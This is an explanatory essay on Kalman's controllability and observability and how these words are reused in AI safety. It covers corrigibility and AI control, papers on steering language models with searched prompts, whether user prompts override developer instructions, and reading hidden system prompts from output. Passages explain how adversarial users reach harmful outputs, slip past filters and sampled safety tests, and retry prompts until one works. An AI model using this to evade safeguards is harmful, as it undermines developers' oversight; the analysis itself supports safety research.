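# Meanings of "control" and "observability" in arguments about AI safety

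## Kalman's two properties and the other uses of the words

"Control", "controllable" and "observable" are technical terms in several fields that arguments about AI safety draw on. The oldest of these uses comes from control theory, the engineering mathematics of steering things such as aircraft and chemical reactors. Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-American engineer, gave "controllable" and "observable" exact definitions in that field in 1960. People who write about AI use the same words for limits on what a system can do, an AI's willingness to accept correction, a research programme, and a kind of logging software.

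Someone could believe both that "language models are provably controllable" and that "advanced AI is uncontrollable" without contradiction, because the two claims use different senses of the word. "Controllable" in the first is close to Kalman's term, which means that for any target within some range, an input exists that brings the system there. "Uncontrollable" in the second means that people could not keep a very capable system from acting against their interests.

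### State, input and output

Kalman's theory is about dynamical systems, meaning things whose condition changes over time according to a rule. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* builds the theory on the notions of state, inputs and outputs. The state is the smallest set of numbers whose present values are enough to predict the system's future behavior, given its future inputs. The inputs are the quantities someone can change from outside, and the outputs are the quantities someone can measure directly. In Kalman's example of a car, the inputs are the accelerator and the steering wheel, and the outputs are the speed, read off a speedometer, and the position, judged by eye.

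In the simplest version time moves in whole steps, and two equations describe everything:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, a list of n numbers, u(t) is the input and y(t) is the output. A, B and C are matrices, or grids of fixed numbers. A determines how the state changes in one step without input, B determines how the input affects the state, and C determines what the instruments measure. The system is linear, so doubling the starting state and all the inputs doubles every later state and every output.

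### The two definitions and their tests

In Kalman's 1960 paper, a state is controllable if some input signal takes it to zero in a finite time, and a system is completely controllable if every state is controllable. Engineers now mostly use a stronger definition, which requires that some sequence of inputs can take the system from any state to any other in a finite time. Kalman also used this definition at times, as quoted in Gilbert (1963). The stronger property is Kalman controllability.

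The two wordings can come apart. Take a system with the rule x(t+1) = 0, whatever the input. Every state goes to zero in a single step, so the system meets the 1960 definition perfectly, and nobody can make it go anywhere else. Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, gave the two trips different names: a state is controllable if an input can take it to zero, and reachable if an input can take the system from zero to it. For the linear systems above, the two coincide whenever A is invertible, meaning that one can work out the previous state from the present one when there is no input. (All the matrices A in the worked examples below are invertible.)

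A system is observable in Kalman's sense if its internal state can be worked out from its inputs and outputs over a finite time. In *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, a set of MIT course notes, Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese find it more natural to define unobservability. They call a state unobservable if starting from it produces the same output as starting from the zero state, whatever the input.

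The meaning of "observability" has changed even within control theory. In his 1968 lectures, Kalman used the word for working out a state from later outputs. He noted that the older literature, beginning with one of his own 1960 papers, had used it for working out a state from earlier outputs. The two properties are equivalent for linear systems with an invertible A.

Both properties have a test that takes a few lines of arithmetic. Start with steering, and write out the first two steps:

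x(1) = A x(0) + B u(0)

x(2) = A² x(0) + AB u(0) + B u(1)

The term A² x(0) is where the system would have drifted after two steps with no input. The inputs can add any combination of the columns of B and AB. After n steps, they can add any combination of the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B. If n of those columns are independent, the inputs can make up any difference between the drift and the target. So the test is whether the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, meaning n independent columns.

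It is enough to consider n steps because Aⁿ is a combination of the lower powers of A, by a standard result of algebra called the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, so a longer run of inputs adds no new direction. Dahleh and colleagues conclude that if the system can get from one state to every other, it can do so in n steps or fewer.

The observability test is similar. The first reading is y(0) = C x(0). The second is y(1) = CA x(0) + CB u(0), and the observer can subtract the last term because the input is known. Each further reading gives another equation for x(0). These equations have a single solution exactly when the matrix with rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n.

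The two tests correspond exactly, which Kalman called the principle of duality. Flipping A across its diagonal, swapping B and C (flipped the same way), and reversing time produces a second, "dual" system. The first system is controllable if and only if the dual one is observable. For the rank tests, the proof takes one line, because the steering matrix of one system is the flipped observation matrix of the other, and flipping a matrix does not change its rank. Duality let Kalman apply his method for finding the best way to steer to a known problem, how best to filter a signal out of noise.

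Duality relates two different systems, though, so it does not imply that a controllable system is also observable. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) gives the example of a small electrical circuit with an inductor, a capacitor and balanced resistors. One combination of the magnetic flux and the electric charge responds to the applied voltage but never shows in the current. Another combination shows in the current but does not respond to the voltage.

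It is also easy to judge a system controllable by eye when it fails the test. Dahleh and colleagues give an example with two state variables that stay constant unless the input moves them, and one input that adds the same amount to both. The difference between the two variables never changes, so an operator can reach only states that keep the starting difference, even though each variable responds to the input.

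Engineers do not always need full observability. Peet's *Observability* describes a weaker property, detectability, which holds when all the unstable states are observable. Any part of the state that the outputs do not show then decays to zero on its own, so an estimate that starts out wrong about that part can still become correct.

### A two-state example worked by hand

Let the state be two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and choose

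A = [[0.5, 0], [0, 1.2]], B = (1, 0), C = (1, 0),

where each inner bracket is one row of the grid. Written out, the rules are:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.2 x₂(t)

y(t) = x₁(t)

The first number halves at each step, and the input also changes it. The second grows by a fifth at each step, and it neither depends on the input nor affects the output.

For the steering test, AB = (0.5, 0), so the columns to compare are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). They point the same way, so the rank is 1 instead of the required 2, and the system is not Kalman controllable. For the observation test, CA = (0.5, 0), and the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) also have rank 1, so the system is not Kalman observable. It is not detectable either, because the output does not show the part of the state that grows.

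If x₂ starts at 0.01, it passes 1 by step 26, reaches about 91 (0.01 × 1.2⁵⁰) by step 50, and exceeds 800,000 by step 100. Meanwhile the output looks normal. If x₁ starts at 1 and the operator applies no input, the readings are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on towards zero, whatever the starting value of x₂.

More testing would not help. A theorem in Kalman's 1963 paper shows that records of inputs and outputs identify only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. An experimenter who tried every possible input on the example would arrive at the one-line rule y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + u(t), which fits all the data without error and describes a stable system. Kalman also found that, for systems whose coefficients change over time, the same input-output behaviour can have one stable and one unstable explanation, even when neither contains any superfluous part.

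(Had the growth factor been 0.8 instead of 1.2, both tests would still have failed, but the system would have been detectable. The hidden number would have shrunk from 0.01 to about 0.0000001 in the same 50 steps, and nobody would have needed to see it.)

Change one entry. Put 0.1 in the upper right corner of A, so that a tenth of x₂ leaks into x₁ at every step:

x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + 0.1 x₂(t) + u(t)

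Now CA = (0.5, 0.1), which is independent of C = (1, 0), so the observation test gives rank 2 and the system is Kalman observable. Two readings are enough to find the hidden number: x₂(0) = 10 × (y(1) − 0.5 y(0) − u(0)). If x₁ starts at zero and nobody intervenes, the output reaches about 13 after 50 steps, which makes the problem visible.

In the steering test, AB is still (0.5, 0) and the rank is still 1, so no input affects x₂. The operator can track the growth of x₂ exactly but cannot change it.

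He can still keep the output y at zero by setting the input at each step to cancel the leak, but x₂ goes on growing. By step 50 this takes an input of about −9.1. Someone who saw only the outputs would notice nothing wrong, because the growth shows only in the inputs. This is why the definition of Kalman observability uses both inputs and outputs.

For the last version, keep the leak and move the input to the second number, B = (0, 1):

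x₁(t+1) = 0.5 x₁(t) + 0.1 x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.2 x₂(t) + u(t)

AB is now (0.1, 1.2), which is independent of (0, 1), so the steering test gives rank 2. The operator can steer both numbers, the first through the second. If the system starts at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.01, the inputs −0.017 and then 0.006 bring both to exactly zero in two steps. If he lets the system run for 50 steps first, the state is about (13, 91). Two inputs still bring it to zero, but they are now about −187 and 94.

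### What the two properties leave out

One textbook chapter, *Controllability and Observability*, loosely describes controllability as "an ability to do whatever we want with our system", then immediately gives the exact definition. The loose description does no harm among engineers who know the definition, but it is badly misleading to other readers, because a system can be controllable in the exact sense and still fail in many ways to do what we want.

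Both tests require A, B and C to be known. When Kalman presented the paper, J. Bray, a British discussant, objected that for plants with 40 to 100 state variables the hard part was designing experiments to find the coefficients. The tests also give only a yes or no answer. If the leak in the second version of the example is 0.000001 instead of 0.1, the rank is still 2, but finding x₂ now means multiplying a small difference between readings by a million, which multiplies any measurement error by the same amount. Kalman ended the paper by asking whether one could treat controllability and observability as numerical quantities instead of "just abstract properties".

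Whether a system is controllable can even depend on the time step the engineer chooses for the model. One of Kalman's examples combines two oscillations, one twice as fast as the other. An engineer who can change the input at any moment can steer the system completely, but one who can change it only once every 2π seconds cannot steer it at all. Both oscillations complete whole cycles in that time, so the effect of a constant input cancels out.

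A second discussant, the Soviet control theorist L. I. Rozonoer, went further, saying that the two concepts were natural and useful but precise only for systems of a specific type. In more general use, he said, they "lose their clarity completely", though one can still grasp them intuitively. Kalman conceded that the remarks about linearity were ultimately correct, and added that basically nothing was known about nonlinear systems at that level of generality. Control theorists have since worked out definitions and tests for many nonlinear systems. Rozonoer's point still holds for anyone who applies the word to a new kind of object, because they have to specify again what the state is, what the inputs are and which targets count.

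The definition also puts no limit on the size of the inputs, an assumption Dahleh and colleagues state explicitly when they derive the rank test. In continuous time, a system that passes the test can therefore reach its target in an arbitrarily short time. The textbook *Control Theory* points out that this is plainly untrue of a car, whose inputs have upper bounds that the theorem ignores.

A single number is enough to show what a bound does. Take

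x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), with u(t) between −1 and 1.

Without the bound, the system passes the test trivially, and the input −1.2x(t) brings any state to zero in one step. With the bound, suppose that x is positive and the operator pushes down as hard as he can. The next state is 1.2x − 1, which is smaller than x only if x is below 5. From 4.9, the state goes to 4.88, then 4.856, and reaches zero on the 22nd step. At 5, his full effort only holds the state in place. From 5.1, the state goes to 5.12, then 5.144, and keeps growing. By symmetry, the same holds for negative states, so he can bring the state to zero only if |x| starts below 5.

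Starting from zero with the input held at 1, the state runs 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368 and keeps growing. The reachable set from zero, meaning all the states that the allowed inputs can produce from that starting point, is therefore the entire number line. But by the fourth step, the state is already too far from zero for any allowed inputs to return it. Reaching every state from zero and returning to zero from every state are equivalent properties for this system when the input is unbounded, but with the bound it has only the first.

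Kalman gave the general result in 1960. When the input of a completely controllable linear system is limited, the parts that do not grow on their own can still return to zero from anywhere, but the parts that do grow can return only from a bounded region around zero. An input that can push in only one direction can also put half the space out of reach. In an exercise in Dahleh and colleagues, the input is confined to values between 0 and 1. If one of the system's natural growth factors is a nonnegative real number, every state reachable from zero lies on one side of a dividing plane.

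Kalman's definition of controllability requires that a suitable input exist, but doesn't specify who chooses it. The rank of the controllability matrix is the same whether the inputs come from the system's owner, a member of the public or a thief. An engineer designing an autopilot can ignore this, since the autopilot supplies the inputs. For a system that takes inputs from strangers, it changes how useful controllability is to the owner, because whoever chooses the inputs can also drive the system to the states the owner most wants to avoid.

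And there is only one hand on the controls. The equations contain u and nothing that works against u. Kalman's papers do treat disturbances, but as random noise, independent from one moment to the next, which an optimal filter averages out as well as it can. An opponent does not average out. Give the bounded example one, who sees each input and then adds a number of his own, w:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

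If w can be anything between −0.5 and 0.5, the operator's best push from a positive state now leads to 1.2x − 0.5 in the worst case. He can be sure of moving the state closer to zero only when |x| is below 2.5, which is half the earlier range. If the opponent is as strong as he is, with w between −1 and 1, there is no state from which he can be sure of doing so, because the opponent can cancel every push and let the state grow by a fifth per step. The matrices A and B are the same in every case, so the rank test gives the same result.

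Finally, neither property implies stability, the tendency of a system to settle down when left alone. The last version of the two-state example is both controllable and observable, but without inputs its state grows without bound. Stability doesn't imply controllability either. The system x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t), which has no input, settles to zero from every starting state but is not Kalman controllable. Kalman was already complaining in 1960 that writers on the subject confused the ability to bring a system to rest with the unrelated requirement that it be stable without control.

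Kalman's controllability is connected to the other uses of "control" through feedback, a rule that computes each input from the current state. One of the main theorems in Kalman's 1968 lectures is that a linear system in continuous time is completely controllable if and only if a suitable feedback rule can give it any growth rates one chooses. A completely controllable system therefore has a stabilising rule, which makes every part of its motion decay to zero. Using that rule still requires knowing the system's matrices, measuring or reconstructing its state, and being able to supply inputs as large as the rule calls for.

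### Reaching every state and staying inside a safe set

Most questions about safety concern whether a system always stays within some region, such as a temperature below the limit or an aircraft above the ground, rather than whether it can reach a particular state. Given a safe set of states, one can ask whether every state in the set has some allowed input that keeps the next state in the set. Answering this question does not answer Kalman's, or vice versa.

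The bounded example passes the rank test, but its input can't always keep it in a safe set. Suppose the safe set is |x| ≤ 6. From 5.5, the strongest allowed push at each step leads to 5.6, then 5.72, and two steps later the state is outside the set. The system x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t), which has no input, fails the rank test, yet once inside the set |x| ≤ 1 it stays there without any steering.

Two further gaps remain even with unlimited inputs. One is that the operator may be able to bring the system to a state but not keep it there. In the last version of the two-state example, he can bring the system to any pair of numbers within two steps, but he can hold it only at pairs in which x₂ is five times x₁. At any other pair, such as (1, 0), the first equation changes x₁ at the next step whatever he does.

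The other gap is that controllability does not restrict the route to the target state. In the same system, the inputs −2.5 and 3 take (1, 0) to zero in two steps, by way of (0.5, −2.5). If the safe set requires x₂ to stay between −1 and 1, this route leaves the safe set, even though it ends inside it. Applying no input would have been safe, since x₁ halves at each step while x₂ stays at zero.

A stricter requirement is that the state stay in the safe set whatever inputs anyone supplies, which means the whole reachable set must lie inside the safe set. An operator who wants to get things done would prefer a large reachable set, while someone guarding against misuse would prefer a small one. In the system x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), with u again between −1 and 1, no sequence of inputs starting from zero brings the state as far as 2 in either direction, because their effects add up to at most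 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on. If every state between −2 and 2 is safe, the system stays safe whoever supplies the inputs. The rank test, which assumes unlimited inputs, passes both this system and the one with the factor 1.2, whose reachable set is unbounded.

A proof that a system can reach every state also proves that it can reach every bad state. It supports a claim of safety only with further premises about who sets the inputs, how large the inputs can be, and what else acts on the system.

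### The other senses

The remaining senses do not come from Kalman's equations, and several are not properties of the AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "control problem", for instance, is a difficulty that people face. In the table, "opponent" means someone or something that tries to defeat the arrangement, not a fault or an accident.

| Sense | Whose property it is | Who acts on whom | Is an opponent assumed? |
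|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem: how the makers of a superintelligent AI could keep it from harming their interests | Nobody's; it is a problem for the makers | The makers try to restrain or shape the AI | Yes, as a possibility: the AI itself |
| Capability control: limiting what an AI is able to do, as opposed to shaping what it wants | The limits placed around or inside the AI | The makers restrict the AI | Often: the limits should hold even if the AI would rather be without them |
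| Corrigibility: accepting correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the overseers | The AI's disposition | The overseers correct the AI, which lets them | No: a corrigible AI is one that does not oppose them |
| AI control: a research programme seeking safety measures that hold even if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not intend, and tries to defeat them | The safety measures around the AI | The developers' measures constrain the AI | Yes, by definition: the AI |
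| Runtime controllability: the ability of a deployed AI system to be halted, overridden, redirected or constrained by an explicit order | The deployed system | An operator gives the system an order | Not by definition |
| Software observability: recording enough about running software to answer new questions about its behaviour | The software together with its recording tools | Engineers read the telemetry, the records that the software emits | No |
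| Monitorability: how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour from what it can read, usually the model's written reasoning | The model and the monitor as a pair | The monitor reads the model's text | Not by definition, though a test can add one |

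## Proofs and tests that language models are controllable

Applying control theory to a language model requires deciding what counts as its state, input and output. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate a reply, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model keeps no memory between runs, so everything that affects the next token is in the text so far, which can therefore serve as the state. The input is the prompt, the text that somebody types in. The output is the generated text, or some measurement of it such as its length.

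(Other choices are possible. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, take the hidden numbers inside a particular type of model as the state, and use "controllability" for how strongly one token affects them.)

Kalman's rank test for linear systems does not apply to this system, because its state is a list of tokens, its rule is nonlinear, and the choice of each token usually involves chance. A prompt also becomes part of the state instead of acting on it from outside. Since a user can put any text into the state by typing it, a meaningful test of controllability has to measure which texts the user can get the model to generate.

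### The first proof

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal analysis of whether a user can steer a language model to any state. Earlier that year, users had led a popular chatbot into replies that readers found spooky or outrageous. The paper examines which such states a hostile user could reach by choosing prompts. The same group also proved a theorem on the companion question of observability.

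Almost all strings of tokens are gibberish, so the paper restricts the targets. It defines a meaning as a class of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent. The classifier ultimately comes from human judgements, and in the simplest case it has two classes, such as toxic and tame. The paper counts a sentence as meaningful if somebody could assemble it from fragments of text on the internet.

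The first claim is that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. The paper's verbal definition of a well-trained model is one that generates all meaningful sentences with high probability. The formal condition is instead that every sentence the model generates with more than some minimum probability is meaningful. A model that only ever produced one sensible sentence would meet that condition, so the claim depends on the verbal definition.

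A small probability of producing a given sentence is little use for steering a model, so the paper introduces a stronger notion, almost certain reachability. A model is controllable in this sense if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads the model to produce that sentence with probability close to 1 in a limited number of steps.

Soatto and colleagues prove that, in a conversation where the user and the bot take turns, one condition is sufficient for steering the most recent tokens to any sequence. The condition is that changing the token at one particular position, while every other token stays fixed, gives a different next token for each choice, so that every token in the dictionary comes up exactly once.

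For example, a toy bot might have the ten digits as its dictionary, read only the last four digits of the text, and output the last digit of their sum. If the text is 3, 1, 4, 1, the bot outputs 9. After the user types a digit, the bot reads 4, 1, 9 and that digit. The first three add up to 14, so a user who wants the bot to output 7 can type 3, which makes the sum 17. The user could get any other output by typing a different digit.

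Real language models do not work this way. After "two plus two equals", a good model gives "four" for almost any choice of the word ten places earlier. The paper instead postulates that in the space of meanings, the map from one state to the next is effectively one-to-one, so that a user can work backwards from a wanted meaning to a prompt. Soatto and colleagues call this postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it is not feasible. Even if the postulate is true, it does not imply the theorem's condition on single tokens. Their experiments concern a different assumption, that a language model can itself judge the meanings that human raters assign. The theorem is therefore valid for models that meet its condition, but it is still a conjecture that actual chatbots are controllable to any meaning.

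Soatto and colleagues conclude that an adversary could steer a bot towards any state, but that its designer can add safeguards, such as a filter on the model's inputs and outputs. They warn that a filter may act too late, because the line between toxic and tame is not sharp. They also argue that a bot must have seen toxic text in training to recognise it well.

The other safeguard is a second input, such as a hidden reminder to be nice, which the designer chooses after seeing the user's input. The adversary tries to reach a toxic state in as few turns as possible, while the designer tries to delay this as long as possible and change the bot's replies as little as possible. The designer can simulate where an unfinished sentence is likely to lead and step in before it gets there. Soatto and colleagues do not expect anyone to be able to compute the best strategy for today's models without further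 simplifying assumptions, so they do not show whether the adversary or the designer would succeed. If the designer can delay the toxic state indefinitely, toxic meanings are no longer in the user's reachable set, and the guarded bot is no longer controllable by the user in the paper's sense.

### What ten tokens can do

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, objected that the restriction to meaningful sentences leaves out unusual inputs and makes the results hard to use in practice, so they dropped it. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target token for each. An automated search then tried to find a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most probable next token. They did this for Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, where the number gives the billions of parameters.

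When the target was the passage's real next token, the search succeeded in 97.16% of 5,000 cases for Falcon-7b and in over 97% for all three models. When the target was one of the 75 tokens that a model already ranked most likely, the search succeeded 89.39% of the time for Falcon-7b and at least 85% of the time for every model. The hardest test drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, and the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46.43%.

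In that last test, prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets the search reached, the prompt length needed was almost unrelated to how unlikely the target had been. An output's low probability in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can produce it.

All these percentages are lower bounds on the reachable set, since a failed search does not show that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper bound for a single layer of self-attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information. If the layer's output from the fixed passage alone has a component at right angles to the target that is larger than kγ, no prompt of k tokens reaches the target. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the passage and the size of the vectors that represent the tokens. The threshold kγ grows in proportion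 to k, so the theorem rules out fewer targets for longer prompts. The theorem does not cover a full model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them.

### GenCtrl and its sample bound

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues at Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford, 2026) measured properties of whole replies, a broader target than a single token. It covered several turns of conversation, and image generators as well as language models.

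Their definitions follow control theory closely. The initial state is the text that opens a conversation, the inputs are the user's prompts, and a fixed function turns each reply into a measurement, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1. The reachable set from an opening is the set of measurements that some sequence of prompts can produce at a given turn. The model is controllable on a set of values if, at some turn, the reachable set from every opening is exactly that set. This is output controllability, which, like Kalman controllability, requires success from every starting point, but concerns a measurement and not the full state.

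No experiment can try every prompt from every opening, so Cheng and colleagues relax the definition. They sort the measurements into N bins and draw prompts at random from a distribution that the tester chooses. They then ignore any bin that comes up with a probability below p. To find all the remaining bins with confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples m has to satisfy

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1−p)).

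If a bin comes up with probability at least p, all m samples miss it with probability at most (1−p)^m. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1−p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

With 10 bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the formula gives 50.3, so 51 samples are enough. If p is one in a million and everything else stays the same, it takes about 5.3 million. The bound assumes nothing about how the model works, which makes it usable on any system that one can query. Cheng and colleagues checked it on one model with 200 repeated runs. The formula asked for 104 samples, and about 40 would have been enough. (One worked example in the paper, about toxicity scores, asks for 2,204 samples where the formula gives 5,073.)

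A second bound sets how many openings to sample. Cheng and colleagues call a bin α-controllable if it can be reached from at least a share 1 − α of openings. Their algorithm samples k openings, estimates the reachable set from each, and keeps only the bins that appear in all of them. It needs k ≥ log(εδ)/log(1−α), where ε is a tolerance for bins kept by mistake and this δ applies only to the sampling of openings. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs at least 57 openings.

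When α is above zero, this procedure can drop a bin that belongs in the set, although a footnote says it never does. In the paper's own illustration, α is 0.25 and three of the four openings can reach each of several reply lengths, so those lengths count as α-controllable. With the same tolerances, the formula gives a sample of 21 openings, which will almost certainly include all four. If the fourth opening never produces a given length, the algorithm drops that length. A low score in the experiments can therefore mean that only a few openings failed.

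### Results by task and model

The main language-model tests used three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, with conversation openings that another model had written. A typical request was for a story with a formality of 25%, for example. If the reply missed the target, the model received the reply's score and an automatic request to try again, for up to five turns in all. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the full range of formality. The table gives the share of the range that was α-controllable by the fifth turn when the prompt included five worked examples.

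| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | Part of the range | Whole range | Whole range |
| An even or an odd number | Not both | Both | Not both |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

No model is best throughout, and success at one task does not predict success at another. Qwen3-4B handled formality and parity perfectly but managed almost nothing on word length, where it tended to fall back on stock sentences about cats and foxes. Telling a model how far off it was did not always help either. Asked for 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B scored 99.72% and then stayed above 99.6% on its next three attempts, although the feedback called each one too formal. (These scores were within the test's tolerance of 10 points.)

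Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the controllable share for formality rose steadily with size. But without worked examples, even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Cheng and colleagues tested no language model above 14 billion parameters, so their results are only weak evidence about the far more capable models that companies now sell.

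Among the image generators tested, FLUX-s came closest to the requested number of objects, with a median error of 3.52 on requests for 0 to 20. Models asked to put an object in a corner tended to put it in the centre.

The test on colour saturation is the most instructive, partly because the paper describes the result in two ways. The main text says that saturation is not controllable. The appendix reports that two models, FLUX-s and SDXL, reached the whole range, but that the saturation requested and the saturation produced had a correlation below 0.1. By the paper's definition, the appendix is right and these two models are output controllable, because for every level of saturation, some prompt in the test produces it, though usually not the one used to request it. Cheng and colleagues measure how closely outputs match requests separately, as calibration. A user who wants a model to follow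 requests needs calibration as well as a large reachable set.

### Who holds the prompt

Soatto and colleagues treat their conclusion that a bot is controllable as a warning. Cheng and colleagues treat controllability as a goal, writing of "developing safer and more reliable controllable AI". In their survey of the field, *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) likewise hope for controllable models that are as trustworthy as electromechanical systems. These views are compatible because Soatto and colleagues imagine an adversary choosing the prompts, while the other two groups mostly imagine a well-meaning user or designer. The mathematics, like Kalman's definition, is the same whoever chooses the input.

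In a deployed chatbot, several people write the text that makes up the state. The developer usually puts instructions at the start, the user adds messages, and the software may paste in documents or web pages by strangers. Bhargava and colleagues point out that we can treat either the developer or the user as the one writing the prompt, and the other's text is then the fixed part of the state.

This is why "the model is steerable by prompts" does not imply "the model is under its developer's control". Suppose a user could steer a model to any output from any starting text. That starting text could be any set of instructions the developer might write, so no instructions could stop the user from getting any output they wanted. A stronger proof of steerability therefore gives developers more reason to doubt that instructions will constrain users. If the developer and the user both had this power,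 whoever wrote last would determine the output.

The experiments do not show whether users or developers have more control over a model. Cheng and colleagues deliberately used openings unrelated to the task, and they cite earlier work in which models took longer to steer when the existing text conflicted with the request.

The inference would be more reasonable for a company that runs a model only on text the company has written, because then nobody else chooses the input. The company would still need to know which prompt gives which result. Bhargava and colleagues needed a computer search to find their prompts, and the saturation test shows that the obvious prompt can be the wrong one.

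None of these papers makes the error outright, and Soatto and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. The survey comes closest, with the phrase "improving reachability and alignment" in its abstract. The two improve together only if the people who gain the added reach want good outputs.

### From "hard to steer" to "hard to misuse"

Cheng and colleagues call controllability "surprisingly fragile", but their results do not support the conclusion that a model that is hard to steer is also hard to misuse.

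The tests used very narrow sets of prompts. The parity task had only two possible opening requests, one for an even number and one for an odd number, so Gemma3-4B's failure on it does not show that no prompt can make the model print an even number. In the formality task, Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input could produce the values they asked for, so they knew that a model could fail the test even when suitable prompts existed. They also state that their guarantees do not carry over to a different distribution of prompts.

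Even within the chosen distribution, the guarantee covers only outputs that occur with probability p or more. If one prompt in a million produces a dangerous answer, the chance that 51 random samples include such a prompt is about 1 in 20,000, so the test will almost certainly miss the answer. The paper says that a target missing from the estimate is unreachable with probability at least 1 − δ, but the theorem shows only that, with this probability, the target is either unreachable or rarer than p. Someone who wants the dangerous answer can also search for a prompt instead of sampling at random. Searches by Bhargava and colleagues found short prompts that produced some tokens the model had ranked least likely.

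Misuse also requires much less than output controllability. In GenCtrl, a model is fully controllable only if it can produce every value in the range from nearly every opening, while a misuser needs only one harmful output from one opening. Qwen3-4B could be steered to only 7% of the range of word lengths, but reaching 7% of a range of dangerous outputs might be enough for misuse.

An attacker doesn't need a prompt to work reliably. A developer would call a prompt useless if it worked once in a thousand tries, but an attacker who can run it 3,000 times, with an independent chance each time, has a 95% chance of at least one success. So the weak notion of reachability that Soatto and colleagues set aside, which allows small probabilities, is often the relevant one for misuse.

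Poor steerability can make a model less safe, because the developer's instructions are also prompts. A model that fails to write as formally as asked may also fail to follow an instruction to avoid some subject.

GenCtrl could still be useful for studying misuse. Cheng and colleagues suggest sorting outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe, to keep the number of samples down. With δ and p both at 0.05, 72 samples are then enough. If all 72 replies are safe, the tester can be confident that fewer than one in twenty prompts drawn in the same way would give an unsafe reply. That is useful to know about ordinary users, but to learn about determined ones, the tester would have to draw or search for the prompts they would try. Cheng and colleagues list reachable sets under adversarial inputs among the future uses of their method.

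## Whether a model's hidden state can be read from its text

The group that gave the first controllability proof also studied the reverse problem of working out what goes on inside a language model from the text it prints. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary language models are observable, in a sense close to Kalman's, as long as the observer can see all the text the model reads. The result does not hold if a prompt is hidden from the observer. The group published the work in 2025 as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*.

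(The old title refers to a half-joking argument that an internal state nobody can see from outside fits a dictionary definition of "feelings". Liu and colleagues add that they are not suggesting language models are sentient.)

### Why the text gives the state away

As in the controllability proof, the state is the text. A model reads at most a fixed number of tokens, c, so the state is a window that holds the last c tokens. At each step the oldest token drops out and the newly chosen one enters at the end:

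x(t+1) = A x(t) + b u(t)

u(t) = π(y(t))

y(t) = φ(x(t))

Here x(t) is the window, A moves every token along by one place, and b puts the new token u(t) in the last place. The language model, φ, turns the window into a long list of numbers, y(t), and π turns those numbers into a token. The user reads u, the printed tokens, whereas the observer in Kalman's equations reads y.

Liu and colleagues use "mental state" to mean y(t) together with the numbers in the model's inner layers. They do not apply the term to the window x(t), which they describe as "just a copy of the data".

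If an observer misses the start of a conversation but sees every token the model prints from then on, then after t steps the observer has seen the last t tokens in the window. After c steps, where c is the window's length, the observer has seen the whole window, which proves the paper's first theorem.

Strictly, this proves what the paper calls reconstructibility, meaning that the observer can work out the present state. Liu and colleagues use "observability" only for working out the starting state. Here the observer may be able to work out the present state but not the starting one, because A discards the oldest token at every step and so isn't invertible. For example, a model might answer "four" to both "two plus two equals" and "three plus one equals", and an observer who sees only the answer can't tell which prompt the model was given.

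To close the gap, the paper also requires that the output include the full starting text or that the observer already know it. A user who typed the whole prompt meets this condition. φ computes the internal numbers from the window, so only one sequence of internal states fits what that user has seen. Two sequences of internal states that give the same visible text are "indistinguishable trajectories". The abstract's claim that current models are observable means that no such pairs exist.

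In this paper, two texts have the same meaning if the model would continue them in the same way. Under a coarser version of the result, an observer who wants to know only the starting text's meaning, not its exact words, still needs that text to be part of the output.

The result also depends on the model passing only tokens from each step to the next. Liu and colleagues proved that some models that can feed lists of numbers back to themselves instead are neither observable nor reconstructible. Their proof constructs one that prints the same token forever, whatever its internal state. It does not show that every model of this kind behaves this way.

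### Two hidden prompts with the same visible text

Users often cannot see the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts at the start of the text. Liu and colleagues represent it as an extra slot outside the sliding window. Ordinary tokens eventually drop out of the window, but the content of this slot can stay for the whole conversation, so waiting for it to drop out does not help the observer.

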